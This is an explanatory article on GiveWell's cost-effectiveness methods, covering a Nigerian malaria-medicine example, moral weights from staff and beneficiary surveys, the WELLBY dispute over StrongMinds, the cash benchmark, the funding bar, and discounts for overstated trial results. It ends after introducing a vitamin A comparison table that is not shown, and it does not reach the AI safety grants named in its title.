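# How GiveWell Estimates Cost-Effectiveness, and Why the Method Is Hard to Apply to AI Safety Grants

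## What GiveWell does and how one of its estimates is put together

GiveWell is a US nonprofit that looks for the charitable programs doing the most good per dollar, mainly in global health and poverty, and directs donors' money to them. Its main tool is the cost-effectiveness analysis, a model that estimates what a program achieves (deaths averted, income gained) for a given sum of money. GiveWell publishes these models along with the reasoning behind its grants.

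GiveWell began with eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they asked private foundations to share what they had found, and the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began working on the question full-time. GiveWell's staff try to work out how many lives each donation saves or improves, according to GiveWell's *Quick Start Guide*. This is harder than looking only at finances, such as the share of a budget that goes to overhead, as some charity evaluators do.

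According to GiveWell (2026), donors gave $616 million in the twelve months to January 2026, and GiveWell directed $427 million to programs in 32 countries. It expects the life-saving grants among them to prevent 86,000 deaths. Its best-known recommendations are its four Top Charities, programs that it recommends to all donors because they have strong evidence and a long record. They distribute malaria nets, preventive malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for infant vaccination. But about $303 million, or 71 percent of the money GiveWell directed, went to other programs, including malnutrition treatment, syphilis screening and water quality.

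Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until recently. It started as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have separate staff and finances, but Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell, 2017). In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Four months later it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for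 2027–2028*, 2026). That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than three times what GiveWell directed from all its donors in 2025.

### Trials and counterfactuals

To estimate what a program achieves, researchers have to know what would have happened without it. They call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual. A child who takes malaria medicine and stays healthy might well have stayed healthy anyway. Comparing families who joined a program with families who did not doesn't help much either, because the first group may be richer or live nearer a clinic.

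A randomized controlled trial gets around the difficulty by assigning people or villages to a program by chance. With enough of them in each group, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the program, so researchers can attribute later differences in illness or death to it. A single trial can still give a wrong result because of bad luck or unusual local conditions, so statisticians often combine several trials into one estimate, a procedure called meta-analysis. When GiveWell assessed a campaign to distribute malaria nets in two Nigerian states in 2021, it took the effect of nets on child deaths from a meta-analysis of 23 randomized trials, which it cites on its *Malaria Consortium* grant page.

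Trials measure how much less malaria there is among children who get the medicine than among children who do not, but that is only part of the counterfactual. GiveWell has to estimate separately whether the children in a given district would have got the medicine from someone else and whether another funder would have paid for the same campaign, because the answers depend on the district and the funders.

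### The basic formula

In an introductory post on its methods, GiveWell names three main ingredients of an estimate: the cost per person reached, the overall burden of the problem, and the effect of the program on that burden. With the later steps added, the calculation looks like this:

value per dollar = (B × E ÷ C) × W × A

B is the burden, the number of deaths (or other harms) expected without the program among the people a grant would reach. E is the share of that burden that the program prevents, usually estimated from trials. C is the cost of reaching those people. The part in brackets is therefore deaths averted per dollar, and its inverse is the cost of averting one death. W is a moral weight, the number of units of value that GiveWell assigns to an outcome so that it can add deaths averted to income gained. A is a series of percentage adjustments for factors the simple product leaves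 out.

A program with several benefits needs a separate burden, effect and weight for each, and the models for the Top Charities have dozens of parameters. The basic structure stays the same, however, so one grant is enough to show how it works.

### A worked example from Nigeria

In seasonal malaria chemoprevention, young children receive monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the season when malaria spreads most. Distributors go door to door, giving each child the first day's tablets and leaving the next two days' tablets with the child's caregiver. National malaria programs lead these campaigns with support from the charity Malaria Consortium. GiveWell has listed Malaria Consortium's program as a Top Charity since 2016 and has recommended more than $500 million in grants to it.

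On its page about the cost of saving a life, GiveWell (2024) works through what $3,000 buys in Nigeria, using a $6.4 million grant from 2023. The table follows those steps, and its last column divides $3,000 by the result in each row.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly courses delivered | $3,000 ÷ $1.37 | 2,189 | $1.37 |
| Children protected for a whole season | 2,189 ÷ 4.4 | 498 | about $6 |
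| Malaria deaths expected in a year without treatment | from mortality estimates | 4.1 | about $730 |
| Those deaths that fall in the malaria season | 4.1 × 0.70 | 2.9 | about $1,000 |
| Deaths averted, before allowing for other funders | 2.9 × 0.46 | 1.3 | about $2,300 |
| Lives saved, after allowing for other funders | 1.3 less about a quarter | 1.0 | about $3,000 |

These costs are consistent with the totals GiveWell reports for the whole grant. At $1.37 per course, $6.4 million pays for a little over 4.6 million courses, and at $3,000 per life, it saves a little over 2,000 children.

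The inputs vary considerably in reliability. The cost per course is among the more reliable ones because it is based on money already spent. In Burkina Faso, for example, Malaria Consortium and other charities spent about $27.75 million between 2018 and 2021 and delivered about 21 million courses, or $1.32 each, according to GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024). This figure excludes what governments contributed in kind. The 4.4 courses per child is an average, since some Nigerian states run the campaign for four months and others for five.

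The figure of 4.1 expected deaths is much less certain. Records of causes of death are unreliable in countries with a lot of malaria, so GiveWell relies mainly on modeled figures from the Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to estimate death and illness by cause. GiveWell is unsure how accurate these figures are. It then raises them because it estimates that malaria contributes to 0.75 deaths from other causes for every death it causes directly. If that ratio holds in this example, about 1.8 of the 4.1 deaths would not be recorded as malaria deaths. GiveWell bases the increase on evidence that malaria control programs have often reduced deaths by more than their effect on malaria alone would explain, but it calls the ratio a highly uncertain best guess.

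The 70 percent is also a rough estimate, which GiveWell based on World Health Organization guidance about where the treatment is suitable and on one academic study.

The 46 percent for Nigeria is far lower than GiveWell's estimate for treated children alone, which is 79 percent fewer malaria deaths during the season. GiveWell bases that estimate on a meta-analysis in which treated children had 75 percent fewer cases of malaria. It assumes that deaths fall in the same proportion as cases, then makes small adjustments. The Nigerian figure also covers older children, who get no medicine but whom GiveWell counts as protected because treating children under five slows the spread of malaria to those around them. The 4.1 deaths include deaths among these older children, and the medicine prevents a smaller share of deaths in the combined group than among treated children.

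The last row adjusts for how other funders respond. If GiveWell pays for a campaign, another funder may move part of its own giving elsewhere, and GiveWell subtracts the effect of that lost funding. It makes no comparable deduction for children who would have got the medicine without any campaign, because it has not heard of the medicine being delivered any other way and so puts their number at practically zero.

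The Nigerian example ends at lives saved, so this one uses GiveWell's figures for Burkina Faso to show the formula's two remaining terms, the moral weight and the adjustments. GiveWell estimates an initial cost there of about $1,500 per child's death averted. With the moral weight for a young child's death, that is 23 times as much good as giving the same money to poor people in cash. Children's lives make up 80 percent of the benefits in the model, deaths averted among older people make up 4 percent, and higher earnings in later life for children who escape malaria make up 16 percent. Including all three raises the multiple to about 29. GiveWell then adjusts it up 19 percent for other benefits and drawbacks, down 8 percent for factors particular to the charity, down 0.3 percent for money that the grant draws in from others, and down 43 percent for money that it displaces. Multiplying these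 together gives 29 × 1.19 × 0.92 × 0.997 × 0.57, or about 18, which matches GiveWell's published result.

### Why a six-dollar treatment saves a life for thousands

People often find the final figure surprisingly high. If a season of medicine costs $6, why does a life cost $3,000?

In the last column of the Nigerian table, the cost rises by the largest factor between children protected and deaths expected, from $6 to about $730, or roughly 120 times. The remaining steps (deaths outside the season, imperfect protection, and the reaction of other funders) together multiply the cost by only about four. Of the 498 children who get the medicine, at least 493 would have lived through the year without it, but nobody can tell in advance which children would die, so the program has to treat them all. Even a medicine that prevented every malaria death in the season, with no other funder changing its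 plans, would cost about $1,000 per life saved at these prices.

Fundraisers have often skipped this step. On its page about its approach to cost-effectiveness, GiveWell (2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on Nothing But Nets, a campaign that told donors in its literature that a $10 net can save a life. Singer compares this claim with the economist Jeffrey Sachs's estimate that every hundred nets save one child a year. If nets last five years, a hundred of them cost $1,000 and save five children, or $200 per child. That is twenty times the advertised price, and Singer points out that it still doesn't account for how many of the delivered nets people use.

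GiveWell's own averages for grants made from 2022 through 2024 are much higher still, according to its page on impact estimates, which it keeps up to date (GiveWell, 2021).

| Program | Cost of one output | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $6 per net delivered | $5,500 |
| Malaria medicine (Malaria Consortium) | $7 per child treated for a season | $4,000 |
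| Vaccination incentives (New Incentives) | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Vitamin A (Helen Keller Intl) | $2 per child supplemented | $3,500 |

The cost of delivering an item or service is a poor guide to the cost of saving a life. Reaching one more infant through New Incentives costs $146, more than twenty times the $6 it costs to deliver a net, yet the estimated cost per life saved is lower. Part of the reason is that the $146 is averaged only over infants whose parents would not have had them vaccinated anyway, while the $6 is averaged over every net that reaches a household.

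Costs also vary within a program. In March 2024, GiveWell made two grants to Malaria Consortium for the same medicine. In Borno, Nigeria, a season of treatment cost $6 per child, and saving a life cost about $3,500. In Togo, the figures were $12 and $6,500. GiveWell therefore decides on grants by estimating the cost-effectiveness of one program in one country or region at a time, rather than giving a charity a single score.

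### What GiveWell uses the figures for

GiveWell calls cost-effectiveness the most important single input into its decisions, but it also calls its estimates "extremely rough". On the page where it publishes its models, GiveWell says it produces these estimates anyway because they let it compare a grant with others it has made or considered, and because building them makes staff think through the relevant issues one at a time.

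Cost-effectiveness estimates can be inaccurate and still rank programs correctly if the errors affect the programs similarly. Suppose official figures overstate malaria deaths by a third everywhere. The estimated cost per life saved would then be too low for both nets and malaria medicine, but the order of the two programs would hardly change. The comparison between malaria medicine and vitamin A would be less reliable, because the error affects only the malaria estimate. This is one reason GiveWell trusts its models to detect large differences but not small ones. A program that saves a life for $5,000 is very probably better than one that needs $50,000, but the models cannot show whether a program at $4,000 is better than one at $4,300. GiveWell rounds its published costs per life up to the nearest $500 to make this imprecision clear.

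In practice, GiveWell mainly asks whether a grant clears the funding bar, a minimum that since May 2026 has been six times the good done by raising poor people's consumption with cash. GiveWell does not design its process to rank programs above the bar. When two estimates are close, it relies on other considerations, especially the organization's track record and the strength of the evidence for the program. It may approve a grant slightly below the bar if the case is otherwise unusually strong, or reject one slightly above it.

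GiveWell leaves some considerations out of its models, such as how well an organization would cope with unexpected events and the value of waiting and keeping its options open. Some of the inputs it does include depend on judgments that it expects donors to disagree about, such as how much a rise in income is worth compared with saving a life, or how far to trust a study. So a careful reader could accept every trial result in the malaria model and still reach a different figure.

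GiveWell's staff build a model in roughly this order:

1. Work out the cost of reaching one person, from past spending and from monitoring data on how many people the program reached.
2. Subtract the people who would have received the same thing anyway.
3. Estimate how many deaths or other harms to expect among the rest without the program.
4. Take the share that the program prevents from trials, with a discount if the trials may overstate it.
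5. Correct that share for differences between the trials' setting and the program's.
6. Convert the outcomes into common units with moral weights, and compare the total with the cash benchmark.
7. Adjust by percentages for side effects and for risks particular to the charity.
8. Adjust for what other funders would have done.
9. Set the result against the funding bar, together with the track record and the strength of the evidence.

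## Comparing deaths averted with income gained

In the Burkina Faso example, GiveWell uses moral weights to add children's lives saved to later earnings. Each weight is a multiple of the good done by doubling one poor person's consumption (the goods and services they use) for a year. Public health researchers often use a different unit, the disability-adjusted life-year, which measures illness and early death but not income.

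On its page about moral weights, GiveWell (2025) gives these values:

| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting the loss of one year of healthy life to disability | 2.3 |
| Averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Averting the death of a child aged five to nine | 134 |
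| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of a person over 80 | 12 |

A program that averts the deaths of 100 one-year-olds therefore produces 12,700 units. To value averting disability, GiveWell also multiplies by severity and duration. Clubfoot in both feet has a severity of 0.237 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), so curing 100 children for 50 years each produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. When a disease kills people of many ages, GiveWell averages the weights according to the ages of those who die. For malaria, the averages are 116 units for averting a death under age five and 73 for averting a later one.

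### Why income counts in doublings

A thousand dollars makes more difference to someone who lives on $1,000 a year than to someone who lives on $2,000. GiveWell assumes that what matters is the proportion by which consumption rises, so that each doubling is worth the same whatever the starting point. In symbols:

units of value per year = log₂(new consumption ÷ old consumption)

An increase in income from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth log₂(2), or 1 unit, while an increase from $2,000 to $3,000 is worth log₂(1.5), or about 0.58. Economists often assume that the value of income is logarithmic, and this fits survey data in which life satisfaction rises by a fairly stable amount with each doubling of income. But if the value of extra money falls faster than a logarithm implies as people get richer, GiveWell's models underrate gains to the very poorest.

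### Where the weights came from

For several years GiveWell asked its staff for their own weights and used the median. In August 2019 the median was 47 units for averting the death of a child under five and 85 for averting the death of anyone older. Staff had thought hard about the question, but most knew little about the lives of the people the programs serve, and the median could jump when staff joined or left.

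GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organization, to ask people in poverty directly. Between May and September 2019, IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two main kinds of question.

In one, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years and asked what respondents would pay for a medicine that would cut this to 15. On average, they would pay about $204 to protect a young child and $169 to protect someone older. Dividing these amounts by the reduction in risk, 5 in 1,000, gives the value respondents implicitly put on one life, roughly $41,000 for a young child and $34,000 for someone older.

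The other method asked people to choose between programs for their community. For example, program A might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while program B might save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers raised the number of cash transfers to see when respondents would switch. About 54 percent switched at some point, 8 percent always chose the cash, and 38 percent chose the extra child's life even when the alternative was $10 million in transfers. These answers implied a value of about $91,000 for a young child's life and $48,000 for an older person's. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports central estimates of $65,906 and $40,721, which are the averages of the two methods' results.

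IDinsight converted the dollar figures into moral weights at what works out to about $285 per doubled year of consumption.

| Method | Death under five | Death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Choice between programs | 318 | 167 |

Respondents thus valued lives more highly against income than staff did, and they put young children first where staff had put adults first. The size of these differences is uncertain, though their direction is fairly clear. Only about 34 percent of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 is the larger risk, and IDinsight based the willingness-to-pay figures on the 62 percent who showed a basic grasp of the arithmetic. People also offered nearly the same amount of money for very different reductions in risk. In pilot interviews, they would pay only about twice as much for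 a medicine that was 30 times as effective. IDinsight would probably have found a much lower value of life if it had asked about a larger reduction in risk. The choice between programs avoids small probabilities, but its average result depends heavily on how an analyst treats the 38 percent who would accept no amount of cash. Some respondents may also have felt that choosing money over a child would sound callous.

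GiveWell settled on a value of 100 units for averting a death at any age, which was between the staff and survey figures for a young child. A year later, it asked about 70 of its largest donors which ages they would save first, because the Ghana and Kenya data were too patchy to separate newborns from toddlers. GiveWell (2020) combined its sources into a curve by age, giving 60 percent of the weight to donors, 30 percent to years of life lost and 10 percent to one staff member whose views were near the median. It scaled the curve so that malaria deaths under and over five averaged 100. The donors therefore influenced only the comparison between ages, since GiveWell carried over the comparison between lives and income from the year before.

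GiveWell calls this approach unsatisfactory, a product of "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". In January 2025 it gave IDinsight $299,083 to look for better methods. When it made the grant, it forecast only a 15 percent chance that a full follow-up survey would change the ratio of 116 to 1 by more than half (GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*). IDinsight ran pilots in Kenya and India with extra checks on comprehension, time to think, and rewards designed to encourage honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, the Kenyan results were broadly similar to those of 2019, and about a quarter of respondents still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. This similarity makes it less likely that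 the first survey's results were a fluke, but both sets of results could share the same bias.

### How a different weight reverses a ranking

Suppose two programs each spend $5,000. One averts the malaria death of a child under five. The other doubles the consumption of 80 people for a year, perhaps by helping them earn more. (The figures are invented.) If doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as one unit of value, the income program produces 80 units, and the ranking depends only on how many units averting the child's death is worth.

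| Weight used | Life-saving program | Income program | Does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff median, August 2019 | 47 | 80 | Income |
| Current weight, with income counted double | 58 | 80 | Income |
| Current weight | 116 | 80 | Life-saving |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 80 | Life-saving |
| Survey, choice between programs | 318 | 80 | Life-saving |

Better trials would not settle which row to use. Trials can measure how many deaths a program averts and how much it raises incomes, but those figures are the same in all five rows. The rows differ in their weights, which are based on values and on surveys of what people prefer.

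In practice the reversal is a little harder to produce, because saving children from disease also raises their later earnings. GiveWell estimates that doubling the value of income would raise its estimates for life-saving programs by about 20 percent. A life-saving program at 10 times the benchmark would rise to 12 times, and an income program at 6 times would also rise to 12.

GiveWell now uses the second row of the table for some grants. In September 2025, it announced that it would set aside up to $10 million for programs that raise incomes, and that it would value income twice as highly as usual when judging them (GiveWell 2025). Saving a life then counts for about 50 doublings of income instead of about 100. GiveWell is in effect acknowledging that reasonable people disagree about this ratio. The change applies only to these grants, and $10 million is less than 3 percent of what GiveWell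 directed in 2024.

### Measuring wellbeing directly

The Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, would replace the whole system. It proposes asking people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10 and counting the points a program adds. One WELLBY is a one-point increase for one person for one year. The institute's *Estimating moral weights* argues that this approach is attractive because a single scale covers poverty, bereavement and mental illness. The approach also uses people's reports of how their lives are going, whereas GiveWell's survey asked about hypothetical trade-offs.

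The method still depends on value judgments, because comparing a death with a year of low income requires deciding how bad death is. The Happier Lives Institute values a young child's death at 154 doublings of consumption, assuming that death is as bad as the wellbeing it takes away. The figure falls to 33 if death is assumed to matter less for young children because their psychological ties to their future selves are weak. GiveWell's figure of 100 lies between these two, and at 33 the income program in the example above would be clearly more cost-effective.

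The practical dispute has been about StrongMinds, a charity that offers group therapy to women with depression. The Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with about 81 for malaria nets and 8 for cash transfers. That would make therapy roughly as cost-effective as one of GiveWell's Top Charities. In GiveWell's 2023 reply, senior researcher Alex Cohen put the figures at 17 for therapy and 70 for nets. He estimated that therapy was about a quarter as cost-effective as the Top Charities, with a plausible range of 5 to 80 percent.

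Most of the gap comes from discounts. Cohen reduced the estimated benefit to account for respondents giving the answers they thought interviewers wanted, unpublished negative studies, weaker results outside trials, benefits that fade, and two doubtful steps in converting depression scores into life satisfaction. Multiplied together, these discounts cut the benefit by about 70 percent. He also assumed much smaller benefits to the rest of the household, though he used a lower cost per patient. Finally, he gave some weight to finding the implications of the institute's numbers unintuitive, for example that a donor should prefer therapy for 20 people to averting a child's death.

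The Happier Lives Institute objected in *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) that the lower figure came from seven adjustments made by researchers, not from new evidence. It considered about half of the reduction supported or at least plausible. It has since cut its own estimate to 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, which suggests that GiveWell was right about the direction, if not the full amount.

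The institute's other objection is harder to answer. The value of a saved life depends on the neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living is no better than being dead. GiveWell set it at 0.5. With average satisfaction of 4.95 and 50 more years of life, averting a death is worth (4.95 − 0.5) × 50, or about 222 WELLBYs. With a neutral point of 3, it is worth 97.5. Under the institute's other assumptions about nets, including a cost of $3,000 per death averted, that change would reduce the benefit of nets from 81 WELLBYs per $1,000 to about 39, just below the institute's revised figure for therapy. If therapy instead produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, as GiveWell estimates, nets would stay ahead until the neutral point passed about 4.3. So the ranking depends partly on trial evidence, which could improve, and partly on a philosophical choice that more trials wouldn't settle.

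### The benchmark

Units of value are hard to picture, so GiveWell compares each program with a benchmark by dividing the program's units per dollar by the benchmark's. The benchmark is the good done per dollar by raising the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day, the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell chose it. That is $785 a year in dollars adjusted for local prices, but the same goods cost far fewer actual dollars in a poor country. GiveWell estimates the benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for roughly $300.

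Until November 2025, GiveWell's benchmark was a real program. GiveDirectly, a nonprofit, sends about $1,000 by mobile phone to poor households in five African countries, with no conditions on how they spend it. GiveWell defined this program as "1x" and measured other programs as multiples of it. In 2024, GiveWell re-examined the evidence and found the program three to four times as cost-effective as it had estimated. *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (GiveWell, 2024) breaks down the change by country. Each row of the table adds one revision to those above it.

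| Revision | Kenya | Rwanda | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gains to people who get no cash | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Fewer child deaths | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Poorer recipients than assumed | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Longer-lasting gains | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The first and largest revision concerns the effect of cash transfers on recipients' neighbors. In a trial covering 10,500 households in western Kenya, Egger and colleagues (2022) found that each dollar given out generated $2.50 of local economic activity, with almost no rise in prices. Recipients spent their money with neighbors, who spent it in turn. At face value, the result would make the neighbors' gains about 180 percent of the recipients' own. GiveWell used 60 to 70 percent, because the estimate was imprecise and four other studies of GiveDirectly had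 found no such gains or slight losses. According to GiveDirectly, GiveWell had previously assumed a small loss to neighbors.

Preliminary results showed a 46 percent fall in deaths among children under five, and GiveWell halved that figure. The large effect on child deaths makes less difference than one might expect because $1 million reaches only about 450 young children, of whom about 23 would otherwise die. Even the full 46 percent reduction would avert about ten of those deaths, at a cost of about $100,000 each.

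The revision about poorer recipients follows from counting income in doublings. GiveWell had assumed that people in all five countries consumed about as much as Kenyans. It now estimates recipients' annual consumption at $652 in Kenya and $470 in Malawi, in price-adjusted dollars, so the same small gain is worth nearly 40 percent more in Malawi than in Kenya.

Keeping GiveDirectly's program as the benchmark would have required GiveWell to divide every published multiple by three or four. GiveWell instead defined a separate benchmark with almost the same value as the old one, so that estimates from before and after November 2025 remain comparable. The new benchmark counts only the recipients' own consumption and leaves out effects on health and on neighbors. GiveWell now rates GiveDirectly's program at three to four times the benchmark, so a program at "10x" is about three times as cost-effective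 as GiveDirectly's.

### The funding bar

GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund everything above it, so the bar falls when it expects more money. The bar was about 10x in early 2023, 8x in November 2025, and 6x by May 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the latest cut may allow around $90 million in grants in 2026 that GiveWell might not otherwise have made, though most of the programs it funds are well above the bar.

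At $300 per unit, averting a young child's death from malaria is worth 116 × $300, or $34,800, of benchmark spending. Counting no other benefits, a program at 8x can spend up to $4,350 to avert that death, and one at 6x can spend up to $5,800. The bar may fall further. Coefficient Giving's bar for its own global health grants is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, which would allow about $7,700.

A lower bar also narrows the lead over giving people money. A program at 6x does about 2.3 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's program in Kenya, and only 1.6 times as much as its program in Malawi. That lead could disappear if GiveWell raised its estimate for cash. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), accepting the Kenyan results on neighbors' gains in full would raise the estimate to between four and six times the benchmark, as would accepting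 unpublished findings that recipients' own gains hardly fade over five to seven years.

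## Discounting trial results that may be overstated

GiveWell discounts many trial results before using them in its models. If staff think a measured effect is larger than the true effect, they multiply it by a factor below one. For example, GiveWell credited GiveDirectly's program with only about a third of the gains that researchers measured among recipients' neighbors in Kenya, and with half of the measured fall in child deaths.

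### Why published effects tend to be too large

If researchers ran the same trial a hundred times, chance would make some estimates too high and others too low, but the average would be about right. However, journals prefer results that are statistically significant, meaning that a program with no effect would produce a result at least that large less than 5 percent of the time, and researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. In a small trial, an estimate usually reaches significance only if chance has pushed it up, so published estimates tend to be too high.

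*Replicability & Generalisability* (Bettle 2023), a guide for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, gives an example. Suppose that a program truly raises some outcome by 0.2 units, and that a trial of it has a standard error of 0.25 (roughly, the typical distance by which chance moves the estimate away from the truth). An estimate is significant only if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.49. Even the smallest significant gain is therefore about two and a half times the true one. A trial of this size has only a 13 percent chance of reaching significance (its power), and when it does, its estimate is on average about three times the true gain.

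The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a Type M error, with M for magnitude. A plainer name is exaggeration error, and its size is a ratio:

exaggeration ratio = average size of the significant estimates ÷ true effect

The ratio falls quickly as trials get larger. The first row below is Bettle's example, and the other two apply the same formula to trials with four and sixteen times as many people.

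| Participants | Standard error | Smallest significant gain | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettle's example | 0.25 | 0.49 | 13% | 3.1 |
| 4 times as many | 0.125 | 0.25 | 36% | 1.65 |
| 16 times as many | 0.0625 | 0.12 | 89% | 1.07 |

Low power is common. The surveys that Bettle cites put median power at about 36 percent in psychology and 18 percent in economics.

Flawed designs add to the problem, and a larger sample doesn't fix them. People may change their behavior when they know researchers are watching, and analysts may try several statistical tests and report the one that worked. Bettle thinks these flaws usually matter less than low power combined with selective publication. Bettle cites a study of 1,910 meta-analyses in which the tendency of small studies to report larger effects explained up to 27 percent of the variation in results, while most other risk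 factors explained 1 or 2 percent. The comparison probably understates some of the other biases because they are harder to measure.

Replications give a rough idea of how much results are overstated in total. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, the average effect was 49 percent of the original. For 18 economics experiments it was 66 percent, and for 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* it was about 50 percent.

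### How GiveWell sets the factor

GiveWell's correction is a single multiplication:

adjusted effect = observed effect × adjustment factor

GiveWell calls the factor an internal validity adjustment or a replicability adjustment. *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), by the British charity evaluator SoGive, defines it as the share of the published effect that 100 perfect trials in exactly the same setting as the original would find on average. The factor does not cover differences between the original setting and the places where a charity works now.

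In December 2023, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* compared several programs.

| Program | Evidence | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Well-run trials with fairly consistent results | Nearly all |
| Vitamin A supplements | Many trials, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s | 74% |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | Non-randomized studies | Much less than all ("relatively steep" discount) |
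| Deworming | One experiment in Kenya, with long follow-up | 13% |

GiveWell discounts the malaria medicine trials least because they had low dropout, sound randomization and consistent results, and because it is clear how the medicine prevents deaths. When GiveWell pooled the trials in 2017, it found a 75 percent fall in malaria cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 82 percent. GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentile estimates for the fall in malaria deaths are now 67 and 85 percent. Across that range, the program's cost-effectiveness varies only from 15 to 19 times the benchmark.

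GiveWell discounts the evidence for deworming much more heavily. Children in Kenya who received extra years of deworming pills earned about 10 percent more as adults. No one has replicated this result elsewhere, and it looks too large given the program's modest effects on schooling. GiveWell therefore multiplies the 10 percent gain by 0.13, which leaves 1.3 percent. The 0.13 multiplier dates from 2019, and GiveWell was still using it at the end of 2023.

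To set the deworming factor, GiveWell started from what its staff would have believed without the experiment. They would have thought a gain of about 1 percent plausible, and the Kenyan result raised that estimate only slightly, to about 1.4 percent. GiveWell then divided the final estimate by the observed effect to get the factor. When evidence is this weak, most of the estimate comes from the starting belief. If the experiment had found a gain of 20 percent, GiveWell would probably have chosen a smaller factor rather than doubling its estimate.

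### When nobody can randomize

Researchers cannot ethically withhold treatment from severely malnourished children to form a control group. They have to compare treated and untreated children without assigning them at random, so the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. For instance, if the families who obtained treatment were also better able to look after a sick child, some of the difference in survival would not be due to the treatment.

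More data would not remove this kind of bias, because it comes from how the groups formed. A study of a million children could have a tiny standard error and still be wrong. GiveWell thinks its malnutrition estimates may be too high because of this bias, and notes that a confidence interval would not reveal the problem, since it reflects only chance. Bettle's guide likewise recommends spending longer on methodological bias when a study is not randomized. The size of the discount then depends on how strong staff think the unrecorded differences are.

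### The vitamin A estimate

Vitamin A is an example of this choice when there are many trials. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) started from a meta-analysis of 19 trials with about 1.2 million children, in which supplements reduced child deaths by 24 percent. Only about 87 percent of the children in the trials had received the capsules, so GiveWell estimated the effect on a child who takes them at 24 ÷ 0.87, or about 27 percent. It then reduced that estimate by a quarter for internal validity, to about 20 percent, before any correction for today's conditions.

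Staff had not written down what effect they expected before seeing the trials, but they judged the 27 percent too high when they compared it with other things they knew. It was among the largest effects they had seen for any child health program. About 60 percent of the children in the trials were short of vitamin A. For the average to be 27 percent, deaths among these children must have fallen by almost 40 percent if the rest benefited a third as much, or by nearly 50 percent if the rest did not benefit at all.

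The results by cause of death were another reason for doubt. GiveWell believes vitamin A works mainly by preventing deaths from diarrhea and measles, but in the same meta-analysis deaths from each fell by only 12 percent, and the measles result could easily have been due to chance. Six of the 19 trials found little or no benefit overall.

These are good reasons for a discount, but no calculation leads from them to 25 percent. Someone who accepted all of them could defend 15 or 40 percent. SoGive's *Vitamin A Supplementation Intervention Report* used the same 24 percent and kept 85 percent of it.

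The choice of statistical model matters more than the discount. The 24 percent figure comes from a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial. A fixed-effect analysis, which assumes the same true effect in every trial, gives 12 percent. The gap is largely due to the Indian trial DEVTA, which covered about a million children and found a fall of just 4 percent. DEVTA has more than 60 percent of the weight in the fixed-effect analysis and about 14 percent in the random-effects analysis. GiveWell prefers random effects because the trials took place among very different populations, which is a sensible reason. But a random-effects analysis also gives more weight to small trials, which selective publication distorts most.

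Rafe Meager and Witold Więcek found statistical signs of publication bias. Correcting for it would have halved the estimated effect. GiveWell's 25 percent discount already included an unspecified allowance for publication bias.

GiveWell replies in its podcast episode *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* that staff pooled only the 11 large trials designed to measure deaths. They also asked two veterans of the field, Keith West and Reynaldo Martorell, whether any such trial had gone unpublished, and both were confident that none had. The 11 trials show a 19 percent reduction in deaths, and GiveWell no longer discounts for publication bias.

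The table compares these approaches. The figures leave out the correction for children who missed their capsules.

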